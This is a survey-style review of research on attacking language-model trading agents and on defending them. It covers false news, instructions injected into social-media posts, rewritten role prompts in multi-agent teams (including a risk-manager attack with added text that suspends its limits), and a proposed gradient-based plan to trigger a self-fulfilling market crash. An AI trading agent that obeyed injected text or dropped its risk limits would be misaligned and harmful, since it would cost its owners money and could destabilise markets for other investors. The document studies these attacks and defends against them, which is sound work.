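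The attacker therefore controlled the trades without reliably causing a loss. The attacker's good news did make the accounts riskier, increasing their largest fall from a peak by an average of 7.9 percentage points. The campaign seems unrealistic, since few people would still believe after two months that the same chief executive had been arrested. To profit, an attacker would also need money to trade against the agent, which the attacker in this study doesn't have. The larger danger may come from many agents reacting to the same report at once (discussed in a later section).

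Trading costs could reverse some of these results. *TradeTrap* included no trading costs, although reversing the tool-choosing agent's instructions raised the number of trades it made from 47 to 391. If each trade had been worth $500 and had cost 0.05 per cent of that amount, the 391 trades would have cost about $98, or 2 per cent of the account, and the agent's reported gain of 0.89 per cent would have become a loss.

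Wang and Saxena's agent uses daily prices, and its orders wait until the next market opening. That leaves hours to run a stronger model, or to search for whether anyone else had reported the arrest. This also weakens their argument that an ordinary investor needs a fast and inexpensive model because news loses its value within minutes. Even TradingAgents, a popular design in which several models discuss each trade, needs only about four minutes per decision.

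No published attack appears to have used the strongest models available in late 2026, or an agent that could search for confirmation before trading. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes Alpha Arena, a public contest with no attacker in which six leading models traded cryptocurrency contracts with real money, and most lost money over a short season. The same survey reports that the Sharpe ratios of trading agents in the study *Profit Mirage* fell by 51 to 62 per cent when the test moved past the date at which the model's training data ended. A model may have partly memorised prices from before that date. The bitcoin test used prices from early 2023, which could be in the training data of many current models, so even the profit its agent made when not under attack may not have come from skill.

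## 2026: Defending trading systems built from several language models

Many trading systems divide each decision among several language models. The best-known design, TradingAgents, imitates the staff of an investment firm. Dividing the work gives a system more chances to catch a false report, but also more models that an attacker can mislead.

### One false post in a simulated firm

Suppose somebody posts on Reddit that a company's finance chief has resigned after admitting fraud. In a system like TradingAgents, the post could pass through four stages:

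1. Analysts each read one kind of information, such as prices, company accounts, news or social media. The social-media analyst puts the resignation in its report.
2. Two researchers debate the reports, one arguing for the stock and one against. The first has no evidence that the resignation is false.
3. A trader reads the debate and proposes selling.
4. A risk manager checks the proposal against the firm's limits and makes the final decision. Selling reduces risk, so it approves.

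Only the analyst model receives the post itself. If its report omits that the claim came from an anonymous account, the later models don't get that information. Their outputs evaluate the claim but add no new evidence.

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, attacked each of these roles in a system modelled on TradingAgents and running on GPT-4.1. The system traded bitcoin and four large US stocks over 61 trading days in early 2026. They counted an attack as successful when it changed the system's decision to the one the attacker wanted, and excluded days when the system would have made that decision anyway.

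| Role attacked | Method | Success, aiming for "sell" | Success, aiming for "buy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| News analyst | False articles, a tenth of the total | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Social-media analyst | Instructions added to a tenth of posts | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| Researcher | Prompt rewritten to argue for one side | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Trader | Prompt rewritten to reverse its goal | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| Risk manager | Added text that suspends its limits | 95.5% | 98.9% |

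An outsider could attempt only the first two attacks. The methods differ too much for the table to rank the roles by weakness, but the last row shows the danger of letting one model both enforce the limits and make the final decision, since no other model reviews its actions. By comparison, raising the share of false articles from 10 to 80 per cent increased the success rate of the "buy" attack only from 19.1 to 30.6 per cent.

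A typical successful attack on the risk manager left the final value of a $100,000 portfolio unchanged, and the average loss was $43 per attempt. The portfolio could hold only assets or cash, so an order to sell had no effect when it held only cash.

### A central aggregator and a debate

Wang and Saxena tested whether the structure of the team affects how well false text works. They compared their single agent with three teams that ended in the same trader:

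- In the chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to the trader.
- In the star, three analysts covering fundamentals, technical indicators and sentiment report separately to an aggregator, which writes a summary for the trader.
- In the debate, three analysts exchange views over two rounds, and the trader reads the full record.

The table gives the share of runs in which the false text changed the action, over eight stocks with five runs each.

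| False text | Single agent | Chain | Star | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Vague market mood | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| One-sided evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| Invented indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Agreeing sources | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| Average | 75% | 28% | 9% | 74% |

Wang and Saxena think the aggregator compares the false claim with the other analysts' reports and the real indicators, then passes on a cautious summary. In the debate, the analysts repeat the claim to one another until all three seem to agree. No team removed the claim, and its key words appeared in an intermediate model's output in every run. The star worked because the trader did not act on them.

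This explanation fits the invented indicators, which contradict real ones. It fits the false fact less well, because nothing in the market data contradicts an arrest or a resignation. Dilution may matter more there, since a technical analyst has little to say about an arrest and the summary may present it as one concern among several. The debate also differs from the star in that its trader reads everything the analysts wrote. Giving that trader a summary instead would show whether the discussion or the full record causes the damage.

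Wang and Saxena put the star's false-alarm rate at about zero because its decisions on ordinary news matched the single agent's. But the ordinary news led to a trade on only one of the eight stocks, and none of it reported a genuine shock. A team that ignores a false report of an arrest would presumably ignore a true one in the same words, so the 9 per cent may reflect a tendency to ignore breaking news in general as much as an ability to resist false reports.

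They also tested an attacker who knew that the target used a debate and added a claim that the analysts had unanimously agreed to sell. On six stocks, this raised the attack's success rate from 97 to 100 per cent against the debate and from 83 to 100 per cent against the single agent. The debate was already failing almost every time, so the test could show little about whether knowing the structure helps. Nobody has published a similar test against the star, which matters more because it is the defence that seemed to work.

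### Votes, summaries and revisions

Na and colleagues also compared structures, using three analysts who covered the market, social media and news. In the first structure, the analysts vote. In the second, they revise their reports after reading each other's, and a decision-maker combines the results. The third is a chain, and in the fourth a single decision-maker reads all three reports directly. These are the success rates when a tenth of the news articles were false:

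| Model and attacker's aim | Vote | Peer revision | Chain | Direct reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, sell | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1, buy | 44.2% | 14.2% | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, sell | 4.1% | 29.0% | 23.2% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, buy | 43.4% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 66.7% |

No structure was best in every case. Voting almost completely stopped the "sell" attack on GPT-4.1 but was the weakest defence against the "buy" attack. A vote protects a system only when the honest analysts agree. On 44.6 per cent of the days when the "buy" attack could succeed, one honest analyst was already voting to buy, so misleading one other analyst produced a majority. Misleading two of the three analysts raised the success rate to 68.7 per cent.

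The figures for Qwen warrant caution because it usually chose to buy even without an attack, leaving only 45 to 106 cases, depending on the structure, in which a "buy" attack could succeed. The success rate also excludes changes in the opposite direction. When Na and colleagues rewrote the market analyst's prompt to make Qwen buy, the success rate was 40 per cent with peer revision and 52 per cent in the chain, but the overall share of "buy" decisions fell in both.

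On average, every team structure resisted the "buy" attacks better than a single agent did. With GPT-4.1, the attacks succeeded 70 per cent of the time against the single agent and 29 to 48 per cent against the teams. With Qwen, the figures were 88 per cent and 60 to 82 per cent. The comparison favours the teams because the average includes the attack that rewrites one agent's prompt, which takes over the whole of a single-agent system but only one analyst in a team.

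Na and colleagues suggest 1/(1 + k) as a rule of thumb for how much of a false signal survives, where k is the number of times the system combines reports before the final decision, or zero if the system votes. Across the four structures, this score correlates with the average success rate at 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.88 for Qwen. With only four points, unrelated numbers would produce correlations at least this strong about 15 and 12 per cent of the time, respectively. The researchers also devised the score after seeing the results.

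The attack reduced returns most for the team structure that had been most profitable. Without an attack, the GPT-4.1 team that voted beat buying and holding by 12.3 percentage points over the quarter, but false news meant to make it buy cut that lead to 0.3 points. The lead of the team with direct reports fell from 5.4 to 1.4 points. These figures exclude trading costs.

### How far a false belief travels

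Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, measured what happens inside a team before it trades. Their system had analysts for social media, company accounts and news, and one or more coordinators who combined the analysts' views into a numerical forecast. It ran on GPT-4o-mini and traded Apple shares in November 2021. The attacker added strongly negative posts to the social-media feed, and the researchers measured how far each model's forecast moved compared with a run without the attack. The table shows the results when 75 per cent of the posts that the system read were the attacker's:

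| Design | Shift in social-media analyst | Shift in final forecast | Change in return over the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No separate analyst | −1.39 | −5.4 points |
| One coordinator | −1.41 | −0.59 | −4.4 points |
| Two coordinators | −1.29 | −0.48 | −1.4 points |
| One optimist, one pessimist | −1.06 | −0.59 | −1.3 points |
| Three coordinators, two sources each | −1.28 | −0.40 | −0.8 points |

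Much of the damping occurs because unaffected forecasts dilute the altered one. If one analyst's forecast shifts by 1.41 and two others don't move, the average shifts by 0.47. The single coordinator's forecast shifted by 0.59, so it resisted the attack less well than a plain average would have. In the last design, each coordinator weighs a different pair of sources. The forecast from the one that compared news with company accounts shifted by only 0.03, because it used sources the attacker could not reach and did not weigh the social-media reports.

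The smaller losses are harder to explain. The optimist and pessimist together produced the same shift in the final forecast as the single coordinator, but less than a third of the loss. Sua and colleagues report each result as a difference from the unattacked run, so a design that held fewer shares to begin with would also show a smaller loss.

They repeated the experiment with a small Qwen model. Adding a second coordinator no longer reduced the shift in the final forecast (0.88 compared with 0.87), but the last two designs in the table cut it to 0.37 and 0.33. Both experiments cover one stock for one month, and the attacker followed a fixed script that did not adapt to the team's structure.

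### Reconciling the three studies

A central decision-maker was the best design in Wang and Saxena's tests but often the worst in Na and colleagues', though the two designs differ. In Wang and Saxena's star, an aggregator summarises the reports before a separate trader decides. Na and colleagues' decision-maker reads the reports directly, much like the trader in Wang and Saxena's debate. Na and colleagues' design was also weakest when the attacker had rewritten an analyst's prompt, which an outsider can't do. False news alone misled its GPT-4.1 version 5.6 and 23.6 per cent of the time, and the star's 9 per cent falls between those figures.

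Results conflict on whether discussion among equal agents protects a trading system. Debate gave no protection with GPT-4o-mini. Peer revision gave the best average protection against "buy" attacks with GPT-4.1, but with Qwen it was the structure that false news misled most easily. Discussion can expose a weak claim or spread it, and the model seems to matter as much as the structure.

### Agreement between models

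Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTTRADE*, propose giving more weight to information on which several models agree. Different language models research a stock independently, and the system splits their reports into separate claims. It groups similar claims from different reports and scores each group:

score = α × support + (1 − α) × cohesion.

Support is the share of models that reported the claim, cohesion is the average similarity of their versions, and α sets the balance between the two. The system gives low-scoring claims less weight. It also gives the trader a fixed summary of price trends over periods of 1 to 360 days, so that the trader has evidence other than a striking story.

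The method can fail when several models find the same false article. Suppose α is 0.5 and all three models report a fake resignation in nearly the same words, with a cohesion of 0.9. The score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. A genuine report with the same cohesion that only two of the three models found scores 0.78. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can suppress correct information that only a minority of models found.

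The system was not tested against an attacker. On three technology stocks in early 2024, filtering by agreement raised the average return from about 10 to 26 per cent, but the largest fall from a peak also rose, from about 3 to 8 per cent. Both grew by a factor of about 2.6, as they would have if the system had simply invested more money in the same rising stocks.

Price trends can expose false claims about prices, but they provide little evidence about an event that has only just happened. A sudden price fall after a post about the event is also weak evidence that the post is true, because other traders may have believed it.

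### Why the wording is not enough

If fake news items look like real ones, a filter that reads only the text can't block 90 per cent of the fakes without also blocking about 90 per cent of the genuine reports. Wang and Saxena therefore argue that researchers should compare defences at the same false-alarm rate on real news.

The argument applies only to fakes that imitate real news well. Models can recognise that some claims are implausible in themselves. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, GPT-5.6 Luna chose to hold in 318 of 324 decisions after reading either the 2013 tweet about explosions at the White House or a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. In 307 of those replies, it wrote that the news needed confirmation. But it sold in 77 per cent of cases after reading an invented headline about an accounting investigation into the company, a much more ordinary event.

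A model can also appear sceptical because it has memorised the event. When given the original 2013 tweet, Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in 28 per cent of decisions, and in most of its other replies it identified the hack or called the tweet a hoax. When the researchers replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President", it sold in 96 per cent.

### Confirmation and the cost of waiting

If a system can't tell from the text whether an item is genuine, it can check where the item came from. A signature on a company filing proves who published it, but not that it is true, and the first genuine reports of an arrest have no such signature. Checking only the publisher's name is even weaker. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets, and all four would probably have passed such a check because they spread through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and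 a press-release service.

Requiring a second, independent outlet to confirm the news is more promising, but no published experiment has tested this by giving a trading agent both real and false news.

None of the fifteen academic trading designs in the same September 2026 review both verifies and cross-checks its news. Seven of the papers describe no protection against manipulated sources. Six received partial credit for combining opinions by methods such as voting or debate, although debate gave no protection in Wang and Saxena's later experiment. The other two received partial credit for using selected or simulated inputs. The ratings cover what the papers describe, so a running system could have protections that its paper omits.

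Waiting for confirmation has a price. Suppose a trader owns a stock when a damaging report appears, and the report is true with probability p. If it is true, waiting costs s, the further fall before confirmation arrives. If it is false, selling at once costs c, the loss from selling in the dip and buying back after the recovery. Waiting is better on average when

p < c / (c + s).

If c is 2 per cent and s is 3 per cent, the trader should wait unless at least 40 per cent of such reports are true. For a trader whose orders can't execute until the next morning, s may be close to zero, and waiting is almost always right. For a fast trader, s is much larger. In 2013, the S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in value within three minutes of the false tweet. TradingAgents needs four minutes for a decision and would have missed the whole fall, so a system that slow loses little by checking the report.

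### Limits on orders and records of inputs

A system can also act on unconfirmed news but limit the size of the trade. In Wang and Saxena's backtest, a false item typically led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 in buying power. Capping trades on unconfirmed news at 10 per cent of buying power would reduce that to $2,000. The cap would have to apply to all unconfirmed items together, since an attacker can post more than one. It would also slow sales after genuine bad news. Wang and Saxena proposed such limits but did not measure their effect on an attack.

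Such limits must operate outside the language model, where no text can override them. US rules already require brokers to block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and EU rules require algorithmic traders to have a function that cancels all open orders. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* examined the public code of seven trading systems and found none that enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. The code of one, QuantAgent, lacked the risk agent and automatic loss limit that its paper describes.

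*AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a stricter design, in which the model can only propose a trade and ordinary software checks whether the owner has authorised it. In a small test, an unprotected agent accepted all 36 unauthorised requests, and one with the rules in its prompt accepted 20. The stricter design accepted none and approved all eight legitimate requests. It would still not stop trades prompted by false news, because selling a stock after bad news is normally authorised.

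A firm needs records of each input to trace the trades that a false headline affected. A system with a memory may store the headline's claim and act on it days later, so the records must link each order to the stored claim and the original headline. Only one study in the survey, NextFund, logged the path from evidence to trade. Tracing is harder when several models work together. In a test on failed multi-model runs that did not involve trading, the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the decisive step only 14.2 per cent.

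## 2025 to 2026: Whether misled models could move a whole market

A false headline typically led Wang and Saxena's agent to commit about $16,000. If an agent sells that amount of a large company's shares, somebody buys them at almost the same price, and any loss falls on the agent's owner. In a crash, people want to sell much faster than others want to buy, so the price drops and everyone who owns the shares loses money, including people who have never used a trading program. Most of the backtests in earlier sections can't show whether misled models could cause a crash, because they replay historical prices that don't react to the models' trades.

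### Two real crashes

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell about 9 per cent and recovered within the hour. The fall followed a large programme of sales, and liquidity declined as prices became more volatile. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* puts the temporary loss at nearly a trillion dollars.

Five years later, the US Department of Justice charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with 22 criminal counts, including fraud and market manipulation. According to Wang and colleagues, Sarao allegedly used an algorithm before the crash to place about $200 million of orders that seemed to bet on a fall, and replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission concluded that this caused significant order imbalances. Later research cast doubt on whether Sarao caused the crash. Both findings could be right, because an imbalance can make a market more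 fragile without causing it to fall.

The small size of Sarao's orders doesn't settle the dispute. A trillion-dollar loss is the fall in share price multiplied by the number of shares in existence, and only a tiny fraction of those shares need to be traded to set the new price.

On 23 April 2013, the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Within three minutes, the S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in value, roughly 1 per cent. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* attributes the fall to automated systems that acted on one unverified headline. But Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many automated systems read the tweet, and it would have alarmed human traders too.

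Machine learning's role in either crash is unknown, because many trading programs follow fixed rules and nobody has shown that a trained model misread the market in 2010 or the tweet in 2013.

### A forecast that makes itself true

Hofweber and colleagues argue that an attacker could crash a market by making forecasting models predict a crash. Their plan has four steps:

1. Train a forecaster for an index such as the Nasdaq on public data.
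2. Estimate the cost of moving each company's share price slightly, and pick out the affordable ones, which are mostly small and lightly traded.
3. Use the forecaster's gradients to find small changes to those prices that make it confidently predict a steep fall in the index.
4. Buy and sell the chosen shares to produce the changes, and revise the plan as other prices move.

If the new prices also mislead investment firms' own models, the firms sell, the index falls and the forecast comes true. Investigators might then find no fault with the models. Comparing two price feeds wouldn't expose the attack either, because the altered prices are real.

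Hofweber and colleagues did not test the plan or estimate its cost. They acknowledge that no attempt is certain to work and that they can't predict how long a fall would last, but they think an attacker could keep trying. They cite the attacks by Goldblum and colleagues and by Nehemya and colleagues as evidence that the steps are feasible, but neither moved a real market price.

The index is hard to move through small companies. If the shares an attacker can afford to move make up 1 per cent of the index and all of them move by 1 per cent, the index moves by 0.01 per cent. To move the whole market, the firms' models would have to give these shares far more importance than their size suggests. The models would also have to predict a steep fall with confidence, but most of the predictors in earlier sections only predict a direction and are right little more often than chance. A firm that knows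 its model is right 53 per cent of the time is unlikely to sell everything because of one forecast.

Wang and Saxena describe a simpler way to cause a crash. Thousands of retail agents read the same public feeds through the same few language models, so one false post could lead many of them to make the same trade at once. Like the self-fulfilling forecast, this requires similar models, shared inputs and enough money behind them. It also requires that too few other traders buy as the price falls, and that trading halts don't stop the selling.

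### Whether the models make the same mistake

Investment firms keep their forecasting models secret, so outsiders can't tell how similar they are. Hofweber and colleagues expect an attack built on one firm's model to fool others because the firms train on much the same public data. But attacks that altered prices transferred most successfully between models with the same inputs and forecast period. Firms forecast over anything from seconds to months, and there is no reason to expect a model that forecasts ten seconds ahead to sell at the same moment as one that forecasts 20 days ahead.

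Retail agents have more in common. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which customers of Robinhood, a US broker, could choose between two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that language models trade more alike as they become more capable. In its simulated markets, adding more language models moved prices closer to the true value, but this benefit disappeared when the models shared a misleading source of information. The market could then be less stable than one made up only of traders acting at random. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a study of a prediction market in which ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. By the usual formula, this means their errors had a correlation of about 0.7.

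*AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because herding here means copying other traders. Agents that ignore one another can still make the same trade if they all rely on the same false headline.

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, the three models that usually sold on a false headline reacted differently from one another when the price fell with no news. GPT-5.6 Luna never traded. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89 per cent of cases after a 6 per cent fall if its position was already losing money, and Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes bought the cheaper shares. False news is therefore more likely to make these agents sell at the same time than are the small price changes in Hofweber and colleagues' plan.

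### How much money the agents control

Robinhood (2026) announced in September that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for trading agents since May. It said the agents used its tools nearly 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Roberts describes this as "transacting", but many of these uses were probably just lookups of prices or holdings.

The accounts hold little money. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said on the company's October earnings call that customers had put more than $250 million into them, according to a Chinese translation of the call (金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026). Robinhood held nearly $400 billion for its customers in total, so the agents controlled about 0.06 per cent of it. The average account had roughly $1,700, about a tenth of the $16,000 that Wang and Saxena's agent typically committed.

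Even if every agent sold everything on the same day, $250 million would be very small in a US share market where hundreds of billions of dollars change hands daily, but it could overwhelm the buyers of a thinly traded stock. The total may also grow quickly. Robinhood, which has roughly 29 million customers, was making agents available in its app to customers with no technical knowledge, and Tenev said that use was accelerating. The brokers eToro and Public and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also let customers connect agents, but Roberts gives no figures for them.

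Robinhood asks customers to approve each trade unless they turn this setting off. Approval would spread the orders over hours and give customers a chance to notice that a headline was false. Robinhood did not publish how many customers had turned approval off, though this may matter more than the number of accounts.

Professional firms control far more money than retail agents. Hofweber and colleagues say forecasting models are widely used in the industry, but they don't estimate how much money would follow a forecast without human review, and their argument depends heavily on that figure.

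### A simulated crash

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tested how many agents it would take to crash a single stock. The simulated stock's true value stays at $100. Value traders buy 80 shares per second for every dollar the price falls below that. Each share sold in excess of purchases lowers the price by $0.0004, or by up to five times as much when volatility reduces liquidity.

If someone sells 120,000 shares evenly over ten minutes, 200 shares reach the market each second. The value traders buy at that rate once the price is $2.50 below value, which is close to the 2.6 per cent fall in the simulation.

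The researchers then added agents that each own 300 shares and decide every four minutes, trading with the probabilities measured for the three language models. Together, 400 agents own the same 120,000 shares. After a false headline, they sell them within about four minutes instead of ten, and the price falls about 9.6 per cent. The table gives the share of runs with a fall of at least 5 per cent when the agents use DeepSeek's decisions, except in the mixed row:

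| Change to the simulation | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% |
| Headline reaches half the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Agents decide at different intervals, from 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |
| Three language models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Exchange's trading pause added | 92% | 100% |

The timing of the agents' decisions made the biggest difference. When they decided at different intervals, 400 agents rarely caused a crash, although 600 did in 97 per cent of runs. Mixing the three models hardly helped, because all of them usually sold in response to the headline.

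The agents could also worsen a price fall that they did not start. A shock modelled on the 2010 flash crash lowered the price by 9.2 per cent without agents and by 17.3 per cent with 400 DeepSeek agents. Luna's agents, which ignored price changes, had no effect on the fall.

Each simulated agent manages $30,000, about 18 times the average Robinhood agent account, so the number of agents understates how much money is involved. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. That is only about 1 per cent of Robinhood's agent accounts, according to the paper, but those agents would own $45 million of one stock, equal to 18 per cent of all the money in the accounts. The simulation supports the claim that agents could crash a thinly traded stock that many of them own, but not the claim that they could crash an index.

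### Buyers and trading halts

In the simulation, the price recovers within minutes because the value traders keep buying. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that buyers might stay away from a crash caused by misled forecasters because they wouldn't recognise its cause, but buyers with their own estimate of the shares' value don't need to know the cause. The simulated value traders know the exact value and never run out of money, so the model probably makes recovery too easy. In a real panic, some buyers would wait to find out whether the bad news was true.

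US exchanges introduced automatic pauses for individual stocks after the 2010 crash. In the simulated version, the price can't move more than 5 per cent away from its average over the previous five minutes, and trading pauses for five minutes if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. In 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, a false headline never triggered a pause.

A steady fall may not trigger the pause, because the price limit follows a moving average. If the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes, the five-minute average drops to $96.80, and the lower limit, 5 per cent below that average, drops to $91.96. The price has lost 8 per cent without reaching the limit. In the simulated 2010 crash, the pause did trigger, and it reduced the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents from 17.3 to 12.9 per cent.

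An attack on a whole index would also be subject to the market-wide halt, which stops US share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day. The halt would give firms time to check their models and look for bargains, but it wouldn't prevent the initial 7 per cent fall. These halts apply during regular trading hours. Robinhood already offers trading through weeknights and plans to add weekends, when there would probably be fewer buyers to absorb selling caused by a false headline.

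Controls on the agents themselves worked better in the simulation. One control froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without consulting the language model, and limited the headline crash to 1.1 per cent. It also halted the agents unnecessarily in calm hours, on average 0.6 times an hour with DeepSeek and 2.4 times with Gemini.

Another control stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3 per cent of a full position. The more familiar stop-loss order, which sells the position at that point, made the price fall by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) had described simultaneous stop-loss sales as a plausible risk.

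### Official warnings and existing rules

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about correlated trading and herding by such agents. Both were responding to a possible danger rather than a crash already caused by agents.

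Existing law covers people who set out to deceive the market. The Commission's definition of manipulation, which Wang and colleagues quote, includes "intentional or willful conduct designed to deceive or defraud investors". Someone who posts a false headline to make agents sell, or who trades only to mislead forecasting models, would fit this description. Hofweber and colleagues note that the law would hardly deter a hostile state.

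The agents' owners are in a different position, because their orders are genuine and they don't intend to deceive anyone. It is also unclear who would be liable for the losses. According to Roberts, Robinhood holds that hosting an agent isn't financial advice and that following its suggestions is like asking a friend or the internet.

The order limits that brokers must already enforce are designed to stop a single customer's oversized or unaffordable order. They wouldn't stop thousands of customers from each selling $1,700 of the same stock. To detect this, a supervisor would need to combine trading records from several brokers and know which orders came from agents. Researchers could apply standard measures of herding to such records, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had used them on live agent trading.
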